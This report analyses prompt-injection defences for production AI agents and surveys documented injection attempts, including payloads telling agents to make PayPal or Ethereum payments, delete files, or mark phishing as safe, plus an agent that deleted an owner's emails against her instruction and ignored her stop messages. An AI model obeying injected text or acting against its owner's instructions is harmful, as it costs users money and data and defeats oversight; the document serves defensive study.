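Alejandro Rioja's *Prompt Injection Defense for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes more than 30 agents that he runs for a consulting business and an indoor pickleball centre in Texas. Several of them read text from strangers, such as Facebook comments, contact forms and reviews. He has seen commenters tell the agent to reply with a discount code and mark them as priority customers, and a contact form with a paragraph of instructions in the company name field.

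Rioja found three defences inadequate. Filters for suspicious phrases missed reworded attacks and flagged harmless text that contained the phrases. Asking the model to report attempts to manipulate it caught obvious cases, but he warns that a good injection can mislead the model into treating it as harmless. He also stopped relying on a single well-written system prompt, because a model update can change how much weight the prompt carries. He now keeps a set of test attacks, based on attempts he has logged, and reruns them after every change of prompt or model.

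He still puts tags around outside text and tells the model to treat it as data. At one point he calls this the most valuable change a developer can make, but he picks permission scoping when he has to choose a single defence. The second answer fits the test results better, since spotlighting barely helped against Wu and colleagues' emails.

Rioja's agents therefore have narrow tools. The one that answers Facebook comments can queue a draft for a person to review, but it has no tool for posting the reply, changing a price or accessing billing data. He skips the review only for minor, easily reversed actions, such as adding an internal note or flagging a record.

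Eduard Klein, who advises companies on AI strategy, built an AI sales development representative (SDR), an agent that researches potential customers and prepares messages to them. Klein (2026) explains in *Can someone hijack your AI SDR* that only one of the agent's seven components reads web pages written by outsiders. That component runs in a sandbox and has no access to his mailbox, no write access to the CRM and no working credentials. When it needs an outside service, it sends its request with a dummy key, and a broker program outside the sandbox replaces the dummy with the real key.

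A second program uses fixed rules to check what passes through the broker. Klein does not rely on a language model for this check, because a prompt injection that works on one model may work on another. His system is a working example of isolation, the design that McKerchar could not find in any mainstream agent framework. Klein says the system took about two weeks of design work and otherwise added almost nothing to his costs.

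Klein has run the system for six months, and its researcher has read only a fixed list of sources that Klein chose. An attacker would have had to get text onto one of those sources. Klein admits that he does not know how the design would cope if the researcher could read the whole web, so his experience is weak evidence about an agent that has to open whatever page a new lead supplies.

Others in the business rank the defences in much the same order. Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, recommends giving most email agents no tool for sending email. Max Corbridge, who tests companies' defences by attacking them and now sells security for agents, told the podcast SE Radio that prompt injection had worked on every AI system he had targeted. He ranks limits on access first. This agreement gives the approach some support, but less than four independent sources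 would, because the sources sell related products and draw on the same published attacks.

### What an injection could still do

Even if a Facebook comment fully misleads Rioja's agent, the agent cannot post anything, so its reply reaches the public only if a reviewer approves the draft. The reviewer will probably notice a discount code that the commenter asked for, but a false fact is harder to catch. For example, the comment might claim that the centre has promised refunds for last week's cancelled bookings, and the agent might draft a polite reply confirming this. A reviewer who doesn't know the policy could easily approve it.

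An injection could also exploit the unreviewed actions by making the agent flag the commenter as a priority customer or write a false note, which a second agent might later read as the company's own record. Rioja recognises this risk and advises treating one agent's output as untrusted when another agent reads it. AppOmni's ServiceNow test showed the danger when the second agent has stronger tools.

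In Klein's design, a web page could give the researcher a false detail about a company, such as that it has 400 employees or has just dropped its supplier. The rules can check that a headcount is a number, but not that it is correct. The false detail would go into the CRM, and another component could use it in a message. Klein says he personally checks everything that goes out to people, but a convincing false detail looks just like good research. The most likely damage is an embarrassing email or time wasted on the wrong customer, which is far less serious than a stolen database.

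A more serious attack would put an instruction in the text that the researcher returns. Under Klein's rule, the sandbox returns data and never instructions, and his system stores whatever comes back as content. The rule is easy to enforce for a date or a choice from a list. It is harder to enforce for a free-text summary, because any model that reads the summary later has the same difficulty telling instructions from data as the researcher did, and may have more tools.

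The broker stops an attacker from stealing a key, but a hijacked researcher can still send requests, and the broker will attach the real key to them. The rules therefore have to restrict which services the researcher may call and what requests it may send them. Since the sandbox contains little private information, a careless rule would expose much less there than in an agent with access to a mailbox.

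AI Tool Dojo's *Prompt Injection Attacks Are Real* reports a stored instruction of this kind, found by a small operator running six unattended agents. One agent had summarised a web page into its long-term memory, including an instruction to route some outgoing messages differently, and loaded that summary again on a later run. The agent's behaviour did not change. The operator thinks this was because the text happened not to match the format of the agent's real instructions, rather than because a defence stopped it.

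A program now searches the agents' memory every hour and removes suspicious entries, and the operator reports no successful memory injection since. But the program can count only the injections it detects, and it relies partly on the kind of phrase matching that Rioja found easy to evade. Early versions of the operator's monitoring also flagged routine messages from its own software as attacks.

### Evidence from larger deployments

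For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in use or being piloted. Every question was optional, so each received fewer answers.

Most of these agents have limited autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. About half of the surveyed systems serve a company's own employees, who can correct errors before a customer sees them.

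These limits exist mainly to make the agents reliable. The interviewed teams put correct output ahead of security, although 69% of the surveyed systems that reported on their data retrieve confidential information. Asked about security, six teams said their agents could only read data, and three said they used sandboxes or simulated environments. One team hid its production systems behind a restricted set of commands. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the user, but reported that the agent could bypass them when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

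EchoLeak showed that a read-only agent can still leak data. A ten-step limit would not have stopped that attack, because it needed only one answer. The limit might have stopped some of the longer BrokenClaw attacks if the person who stepped in had understood what the agent was doing.

Of the survey's 31 respondents to a question about oversight, 74% said that people check their agent's output. This includes testing during development, so it is not the share of agents that wait for approval before acting. Pan and colleagues did not measure attacks. They recruited largely through their own professional networks and events, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole industry.

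Salesforce's *100 Million Missed Opportunities Later, We Found a Better Way To Sell* (2025) describes an Agentforce agent that follows up the company's own sales leads by email. Between July and 1 October 2025, the agent worked through 68,000 leads, sent 156,000 emails, received 2,400 replies and booked 800 meetings. It writes its first email from the details in the lead's record, which often come from a web form.

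Unlike the independent operators' accounts, this one comes from a named company with real customers and a large number of messages. The figures show that the agent was useful, but the article does not discuss injection, so they don't show whether it was secure. During the agent's first weeks, Salesforce was not yet enforcing the URL allowlist that it introduced after ForcedLeak.

A sales agent is also hard to protect by restricting its recipients. Nylas recommends using code to check every recipient against a short approved list, and says that most internal agents write to fewer than 20 addresses. Salesforce's agent has to write to tens of thousands of strangers, and an attacker who fills in the form can supply the address. It would be more practical to let the agent read only product documents and the record of the lead it is writing to.

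### The deleted inbox

Safeguards can also fail when nobody is attacking. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. The agent deleted more than 200 messages anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software summarises earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more. The summary left out her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had already deleted the instructions to be proactive that she could find, and that she had not fully worked out what went wrong. Later accounts, including Fortune (2026)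 and Krebs on Security (2026), draw on her posts and screenshots, so the compaction explanation is plausible but remains her own diagnosis.

Her request that the agent wait for approval existed only as text in the conversation. No code blocked the deletions, so nothing prevented them once that text was lost. Testing on a small inbox could not reveal this problem because the conversation never became long enough to need summarising. A company that tests an agent on a few sample messages could miss the same problem.

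A summary could likewise drop a rule against obeying instructions in emails. A stranger might be able to trigger the compaction by sending very long emails, though no operator reports such an attack.

Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. Her screenshot shows four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the last in capitals, while the agent kept running commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it. A message is only more input for the model, so an emergency stop has to end the process itself, and the owner has to be able to trigger it from anywhere.

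The agent deleted the mail through terminal commands, so removing the mail tool's "delete" button would not have been enough. It is safer to give such an agent permission to read the mailbox but not to delete from it. The agent could then have produced its list of suggestions but could not have deleted any mail, even if it lost the instruction to wait.

### Confidential mail that Copilot should have ignored

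Microsoft lets a company's administrators write a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing emails and documents with a certain label, such as "Confidential". This limit does not depend on the model retaining an instruction, but it failed too, in early 2026.

According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a fault in Microsoft's code let Copilot Chat pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported it on 21 January, and Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February. After the fix arrived, the site's author tested the policy with a labelled message about an invented project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content.

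Other folders worked as intended, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent reply can contain the whole thread, including the other person's messages.

Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. That fairly describes the direct harm, because an employee who asks about her own sent mail learns nothing secret. But a company uses such a policy to keep the text away from the AI as well as from other people. During those weeks, an attack like EchoLeak could have reached labelled mail that the policy should have excluded. No source reports that this happened.

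The Copilot fault was easier to find and repair than the failure of Yue's instruction. Her instruction worked until her agent's conversation grew too long, whereas the Copilot fault affected two known folders and Microsoft could correct it for every customer with one update. It is still better to set a limit in code than in an instruction, provided that someone tests it. Office365ITPros notes that Sent Items is an obvious folder to check, yet customers were the ones who reported the fault. A company could test for such faults by leaving a harmless labelled message in each folder and regularly asking Copilot about it.

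### Salesforce's scripted rules

Salesforce had the problem of forgotten instructions with many customers. In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that the company was moving Agentforce towards simple, rule-based automation. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reports that Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president, said everyone at Salesforce had trusted the models more a year earlier. She cited the models' randomness and their tendency not to follow specific instructions.

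Salesforce denied that it was giving up on language models. Madhav Thattai, an executive in its AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the models reason less consistently as a process becomes more complex. In finance or healthcare, he said, "90% consistency is not okay". At that rate, a company with 10,000 cases a month would handle 1,000 wrongly.

The home security company Vivint told its Agentforce agent to send customers a satisfaction survey after every interaction, but sometimes the agent did not. Cygnus Alpha also reports that, according to Salesforce's chief technology officer, models start to omit instructions when given more than eight. *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* cites the same problems but describes the new controls as normal engineering rather than a retreat. The figure of eight is at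 best a rule of thumb, because neither account describes a test behind it and Irarrázaval's assistant kept its secret with about fifteen lines of rules.

Salesforce's Agent Script lets developers set parts of a process in code. According to Salesforce's guidance for software architects, the model in earlier versions of Agentforce made every decision as it went along, and nothing guaranteed that it would follow a particular path. With a script, a developer can require a service agent to look up a customer's membership and order history before it does anything else, while the model still interprets the request and writes the reply. Kharrat, who manages Agentforce products, ranks the available controls in six levels. At the lowest level, the model chooses freely among actions. The second level is written instructions, and the sixth and highest is Agent Script.

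Scripts were meant to make agents consistent, but they also limit what an injection can do. Suppose a script for changing a customer's email address always confirms the change with the customer at the old address first. Text in a support ticket cannot make the agent skip that step, because the step runs whatever the model outputs. The text can still affect anything the script leaves to the model, such as interpreting the customer's request.

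Some decisions are hard to script. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a service agent that recommended competitors' software to Salesforce's own customers. The company then strictly barred it from mentioning any other firm's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce next told the agent to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. This worked better, but it is still a written instruction that leaves the decision to the model.

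Making scripts available on a platform does not protect agents that work without them. Agent Script already existed when Zenity reported SalesBleed in June 2026.

### What approval gates cost

Rioja, Klein and Nylas all rely on a person to catch what the other defences miss. None of them reports how many drafts the reviewers reject, and neither does Salesforce for its sales agent. The best measurements come from programming, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require approval before it runs a command or changes a file.

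Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93%. A high rate alone does not prove that people are careless, since most commands are probably safe. But in a test described by Hyrax, a site for software developers, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

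A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic published the comparison when it made the classifier the default in place of manual approval, so it had an interest in the result. The classifier and the people judged the same commands, so apparently nobody reworded a command after the classifier blocked it, as an adaptive attacker would. The 89% is therefore not a good enough reason for a company to rely only on a classifier to approve its outgoing mail.

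The 13.6% figure does not apply directly to email either, because a short reply to a customer is easier to judge than a line of code, and a reviewer may know the customer. But a fall like the one from 17% to 5% probably occurs in any queue where nearly every item is harmless.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but approve almost every individual command. Some of the rejected plans were no doubt poor rather than dangerous, but a company may still get closer review by showing a reviewer one proposed change to fifty customer records instead of fifty separate requests.

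Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder reports that they grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. Watching and interrupting can work for programming, where a developer can usually undo a change. It is a poor substitute for approval when the agent sends email, because nobody can recall a sent message. Interrupting can also have no effect, as happened to Yue.

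Making an agent wait for a person also delays its replies. Salesforce says its agent contacts a new lead within minutes, and that the first company to respond usually wins the deal. A company that made its agent wait would lose this advantage on enquiries that arrive at night. Some companies can accept delays. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some of the interviewed teams processed requests overnight.

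The labour itself may be affordable. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each of the 156,000 emails that Salesforce's agent sent, the work would take

156,000 × 30 seconds = 1,300 hours,

or roughly three people working full time for those three months, in a company with about 400 sales development staff. But each of them would have to judge 120 nearly identical emails an hour, all day, and the programming test suggests how little they would catch by the end. Salesforce plans instead to have one person oversee 15,000 leads a month with an agent's help, up from 500, which leaves less than 40 seconds for each lead.

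Nylas suggests having a person review only risky actions, which it estimates are 5% to 10% of the total. It gives no data for this estimate. One of its examples of a risky action is writing to a new domain, which for a sales agent would mean reviewing almost every first message. A company would do better to select drafts for review by their content, such as any mention of a refund, a price or bank details.

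Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the model wrote the explanation she reads. For example, an AI support agent might request permission to change a delivery address and say that the customer has confirmed it. If a prompt injection misled the agent, that explanation may also come from the attacker.

The facts on the approval screen should therefore come from the software around the model, as should warnings to OpenClaw's owners. The screen could also show the original message that led to the request. A research agent like Klein's could attach the source of each fact, so the person checking a draft can open the page behind a surprising claim. Checking original messages and sources takes longer than reading a summary, which is another reason to ask for approval less often.

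Isolation reduces the number of permission requests, because a component that can do no harm does not need approval. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability. For a mail or sales agent whose job seldom changes, a company would do most of that work once, whereas a reviewer has to check every message.

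## How much evidence there is of attacks on real users

A company deciding how many of its agent's messages to check needs to know how often attackers send injections and how often the injections work. Threat researchers published several counts in 2026, but the counts measure different things, and press reports often combine them.

A visitor who puts an instruction in the description field of the furniture firm's contact form, for example, has only added text to a database. If an employee asks for a summary of the lead, the text reaches an agent. If the agent then raises the lead's priority, the text has changed its behaviour. The firm is harmed only if there is a further consequence, such as the visitor getting an undeserved discount or another customer's address.

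The expected number of losses is

*L* = *N* × *r* × *b* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of injected texts in circulation, *r* is the average number of times an agent reads each one, *b* is the share of those readings in which the agent obeys, and *h* is the share of obeyed instructions that cause a loss. Tests such as those by Wu and colleagues measure *b* for attacks that the researchers chose. Threat researchers mostly report on *N*, because a web crawler or a mail filter can count texts. Without figures for the rest, nobody can convert a rise in *N* into a number of victims.

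### Injected text on the web

The largest search was Google's, which covered public web pages using Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, mostly from the English-speaking web. Software first picked out pages containing phrases common in injections, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then checked whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the results. Most of the first matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote injections to explain them.

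Many of the genuine injections were pranks, advice to AI summarisers, attempts to keep agents away, or self-promotion by businesses. A small number tried to steal data, and some told the agent to delete every file on the user's machine. Google thought that most of these came from individual website owners experimenting or joking, and that the deletion command was unlikely to work.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

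Google also found few advanced attacks, but a search for known phrases is bound to find mostly crude ones. It could easily miss the restructuring email that OpenAI described, which reads like ordinary office correspondence. Google acknowledges that it may have missed unusual wording and that the archive it searched, Common Crawl, leaves out most social media. The archive doesn't contain private mailboxes or customer databases either.

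The security company Forcepoint searched live websites for similar phrases and published its results the same week. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten verified cases. One was an instruction for the AI to credit a named consultant and recommend his services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Another contained full instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint's researcher Mayur Sewani took the exact amount, address and steps as a sign that the attacker meant the payload to work immediately rather than just to probe. These details are some evidence of intent, but they don't show that any agent sent the money.

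Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases it found by monitoring the web. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output, and 14.2% of the injections were meant to destroy data. Unit 42 does not say how many pages these percentages are based on. It had little information about which injections worked, so it rates severity by what the attacker intended. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database is therefore rated critical even if no agent has ever followed it.

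One of Unit 42's cases is clearly criminal. A working scam page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking system in use.

Forcepoint's ten cases and Unit 42's twelve probably overlap. Both collections include an instruction for a $5,000 PayPal payment and a page with metadata meant to send agents to a Stripe donation link. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it interprets as a sign of organised tools. People copying one another's text could also produce this pattern.

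### Injected text in email

Email is harder to study because only the companies that carry or filter it can search it. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

The prompts were inside links, many of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may favour the company when answering an unrelated question weeks later. As in SearchLeak, the assistant receives the text as the user's own request.

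Every sender was a real business, not a criminal group, and one was a security vendor. Free software lets website owners add the buttons easily, which helps explain why the practice spread. These cases are good evidence that people other than researchers direct injections at ordinary users.

The study is weaker evidence of harm. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours in Copilot. Microsoft's security product can match such links with records of who clicked them, but the study gives no count of clicks or altered memories. Even a user who bought something on a biased recommendation would find it hard to prove that the planted instruction caused the purchase.

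Criminals also hide text in email, though usually to get past a filter. Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email security company Sublime, describe phishing messages padded with an Adidas newsletter or part of a romance novel, in type too small or too pale for a person to read. The senders hope an AI filter will judge the whole message by its harmless part. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in one week, and added, "We did not see it work."

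Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection, but the hidden text contains no instruction. It is more like the older trick of padding spam with innocent words, and counting it as prompt injection would exaggerate how often anyone tries to redirect an agent. Bertiger and Wescott say that the kind of injection that makes headlines, such as a command to ignore previous instructions, is less than 1% of what they see. They describe attacks on agents that manage mailboxes as mostly proofs of concept, and expect few real attacks until such agents become common.

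Some phishing emails contain instructions for an AI. A fake Booking.com invoice sent on 6 September 2025 included text telling any language model that read it to classify the message as low-risk, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. This was a real attack, since the attachment exploited an old Windows flaw, but the AI instructions were aimed at the security scanner. StrongestLayer, the security company that found the email, sells a competing kind of protection.

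The closest match to the attacks in the earlier sections is a campaign that the security company Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, each message had a password-protected attachment for the employee and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. If the employee overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent and legitimate. Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden text telling the assistant to add a false task for changing a supplier's payment details.

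For these emails to work, the agent only has to repeat a false statement to an employee who trusts its summaries, which is much less than EchoLeak required. The agent does not have to send anything, open a web address or change a record, so URL allowlists and narrow permissions offer little protection. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details, which would help if the person approving checked with the supplier instead of rereading the summary. Barracuda does not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine reports no case in which an assistant followed the instructions.

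Nearly all these researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit from alarm about them. Bertiger and Wescott's scepticism is more persuasive because it runs against their employer's commercial interest. Google's interests are mixed, because it sells security products but also wants people to trust its agents.

### Tools for sale

Criminals can now buy tools for writing prompt injections. Proofpoint, an email security company, found subscriptions starting at about $150 a month for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) dates the finding to July 2026. Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF meant to make an agent find spreadsheets and send them out.

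An advertisement for a tool shows that the seller expects to find buyers, but it doesn't prove that the tool works, since criminals also cheat one another. Proofpoint itself calls the techniques "still experimental" and, as Underhill notes, had not established that they were widely used. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Proofpoint says attackers still rely mostly on deceiving people because that remains effective. A criminal who can get a password with an ordinary phishing email has little reason to learn how a particular agent handles email.

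The price could still change who attempts these attacks. Aim's specialists took about three months to develop EchoLeak, but a subscriber needs only money and a list of addresses.

The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting agents to tools) rose by 67%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). That figure combines all three topics, and criminals also discuss agents as tools for their own work. One seller, for example, was offering an agent that scans other people's systems for weaknesses. Mentions of injection alone could have risen by much more or much less than 67%.

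### From text to changed behaviour

Researchers at Zscaler followed an injection further than the others. They found two live websites with hidden instructions for agents. One offered developers a Python package and asked human visitors to pay for a key. The page also contained hidden instructions for agents on how to pay the same supposed licence fee in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

Zscaler then built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 language models. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that four of them made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test estimates *b* for one page.

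Ethereum transfers are public, so the researchers could also look for victims. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the 0.0012 ETH that the page demanded. This is one of the few checks for actual losses in any of these studies. The attacker may have had other wallets, and the payments this one did receive could have come from related sites that asked for different sums. Even a payment of 0.0012 ETH would not have proved that an agent sent it, because the page also asked people for money.

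Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects the attacker kept the demands between $1 and $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. A company that requires approval only for large payments would not be asked to approve any of these. A daily limit on an agent's total spending, or a list of approved payees, would offer better protection.

Evidence that injection attempts reach agents reading email and customer messages comes mainly from the agents' operators. Rioja's agents received comments asking for discount codes, and another small operator found an injected instruction in an agent's memory. According to both accounts, the agents did not carry out the instructions. The two operators chose to come forward, and they could report only what they noticed.

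### No confirmed loss through an injected email

A confirmed loss might appear in sources such as vendors' advisories, government records of exploited flaws, incident databases and threat reports. Microsoft says it fixed EchoLeak before the flaw affected customers, and Salesforce declined to say whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak. The US agency CISA listed no known exploitation of EchoLeak or BodySnatcher when it assessed them. The reports from Google, Unit 42, Forcepoint, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Barracuda describe attempts, tools and tests. None of these sources identifies a person or company that lost data or money because an agent obeyed an injected email or CRM record.

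Losses may still have occurred. A regulator could have a case in an unpublished file, or a company could have reported stolen data in a breach notice without saying how the thief got it. The best-documented harm to a real user's mailbox in the earlier sections is the deletion of Summer Yue's messages, which did not involve an attacker.

In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password, to take data from Salesforce customers. They got in through Drift, a chat agent sold by the company Salesloft, which the customers had connected to their Salesforce databases. The tokens let them request the data directly, without manipulating a language model. The theft is easy to mistake for a prompt injection because news of ForcedLeak, which also involved Salesforce data and AI agents, followed within weeks, in September.

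Prompt rules, data marking and injection classifiers would therefore not have prevented the Drift theft. The company could have limited the damage by giving each token access to fewer records and making it expire sooner. Drift is an AI agent product, but including it in a list of "AI agent breaches" misleads readers about the risk of injection. The theft also shows that attackers can steal a company's customer records without using injection.

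### How a finding grows in the retelling

Some accounts report attempted attacks as successful. AI News (2026) wrote that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers, but Google had described what the injections would do "if successful" and doubted that some of them would work. AgentGuard's *Web-based indirect prompt injection in agent browsing* lists agents sending users' data to attackers among the outcomes Unit 42 observed. Unit 42's article reports pages containing injections but no agents that obeyed them. AgentGuard (not AppOmni's product of the same name) offers its subscribers protection against the attack.

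Numbers can also change when a report is summarised. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the practice involved over 50 companies, but Microsoft found about 50 prompts from 31 companies. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, and the software seems to have given the number of prompts as the number of companies. Anyone counting incidents from such databases would need to check the original reports.

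A story about procurement agents is harder to check. Daily AI Bites' *The Hidden Security Crisis in AI Agents* (2026) says attackers altered the agents' memory to show a purchase approval limit of $500,000 instead of the real $10,000. The agents then supposedly approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. The article credits research that Zenity Labs published in April 2026, but gives no title or link. It does not name the company that lost the money, the product, or the suppliers that received the orders.

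The story therefore can't be traced beyond Zenity's name. At $500,000 or less each, there must have been at least ten orders, and a fraud of that size would normally leave invoices, bank transfers and probably an insurance claim, but the article cites none of these. Zenity's work on Salesforce consisted of demonstrations, so a test or an imagined scenario may have been retold as a real incident, but that is a guess. Until somebody finds the original research or identifies a victim, the story should not count as a confirmed loss. The same goes for the article's next example, in which an unnamed financial company's agent reportedly gave attackers access to account information.

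The article is more specific about Aonan Guan, a security researcher who got coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal secret keys. It names the products, describes the three attacks, and gives two of the rewards, $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub. A reader could check those details with the companies.

### Why an incident could stay hidden

Missing records are the first obstacle to discovering an incident. KnowBe4's *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk* says most organisations do not yet log what their agents do in enough detail. KnowBe4 sells security for email and agents, but the point is sound. A log showing that an agent opened a customer record is of little use in detecting an attack unless it also shows what text from outsiders was in the prompt at the time, and who sent it. Keeping every prompt would solve this, but the company would then have a second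 copy of its confidential mail to protect.

Employees also use agents their employers don't know about. KnowBe4 found that 43% of workers share sensitive data with AI tools without permission. If an employee connects a private assistant to her work mailbox, the employer may have no record of its tool calls.

Records can also expire before anyone knows what to look for. The searches Microsoft suggests for finding planted recommendations go back at most 30 days. Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak only after fixing it, so a customer with 30 days of data who began looking on the day of disclosure would have seen, at best, the last few weeks in which the attack still worked.

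A successful injection can also look like normal use. An attacker with a stolen password may log in from an unfamiliar country or at an odd hour, which security software can detect. A redirected agent is already logged in and reads the same mail and customer records as it does every day. Underhill advises companies to watch for unexpected file access or outgoing connections soon after an agent processes outside content. That would help more with a summarising agent, which should have little reason to contact other servers, than with a sales agent that writes to strangers all day.

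Victims may put the loss in the wrong category. Suppose an employee's assistant follows hidden text in an email, like the kind Barracuda found, and writes in its summary that a supplier has changed banks. If the employee then pays a false invoice, the police, bank and insurer would probably record invoice fraud. Nobody would have a reason to examine the email's hidden text, so the assistant's part would not appear in any statistics.

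The law does not fill this gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires companies to tell a regulator about breaches of personal data that may put people at risk. It doesn't require them to report failed attempts, and regulators don't have to publish the reports they receive. An injection that changed a sales forecast or deleted internal notes might involve no personal data. Vendors also have some freedom over whether to disclose flaws. SalesBleed has no entry in the public CVE catalogue, and Daily AI Bites says that none of the three companies in Guan's case published an advisory.

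The lack of confirmed cases could therefore mean that few attacks have succeeded, or that many have and nobody recognised them. The threat reports somewhat support the first explanation, since most of the injections they describe were crude or had aims other than stealing from a mailbox. According to Menlo, many consumers have connected an agent to their email, so Bertiger and Wescott's view that mailbox agents are still too rare to attract attackers is less convincing than it was.

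Microsoft and Google could reduce the uncertainty, because each runs both a mail service and an agent that reads the mail. They could estimate *r* and *b* for real mail by counting how many messages with hidden instructions reached the agent, and how often it then requested a tool call that the user's task did not need. Neither Google's search of the web nor Microsoft's study of email links includes these counts.
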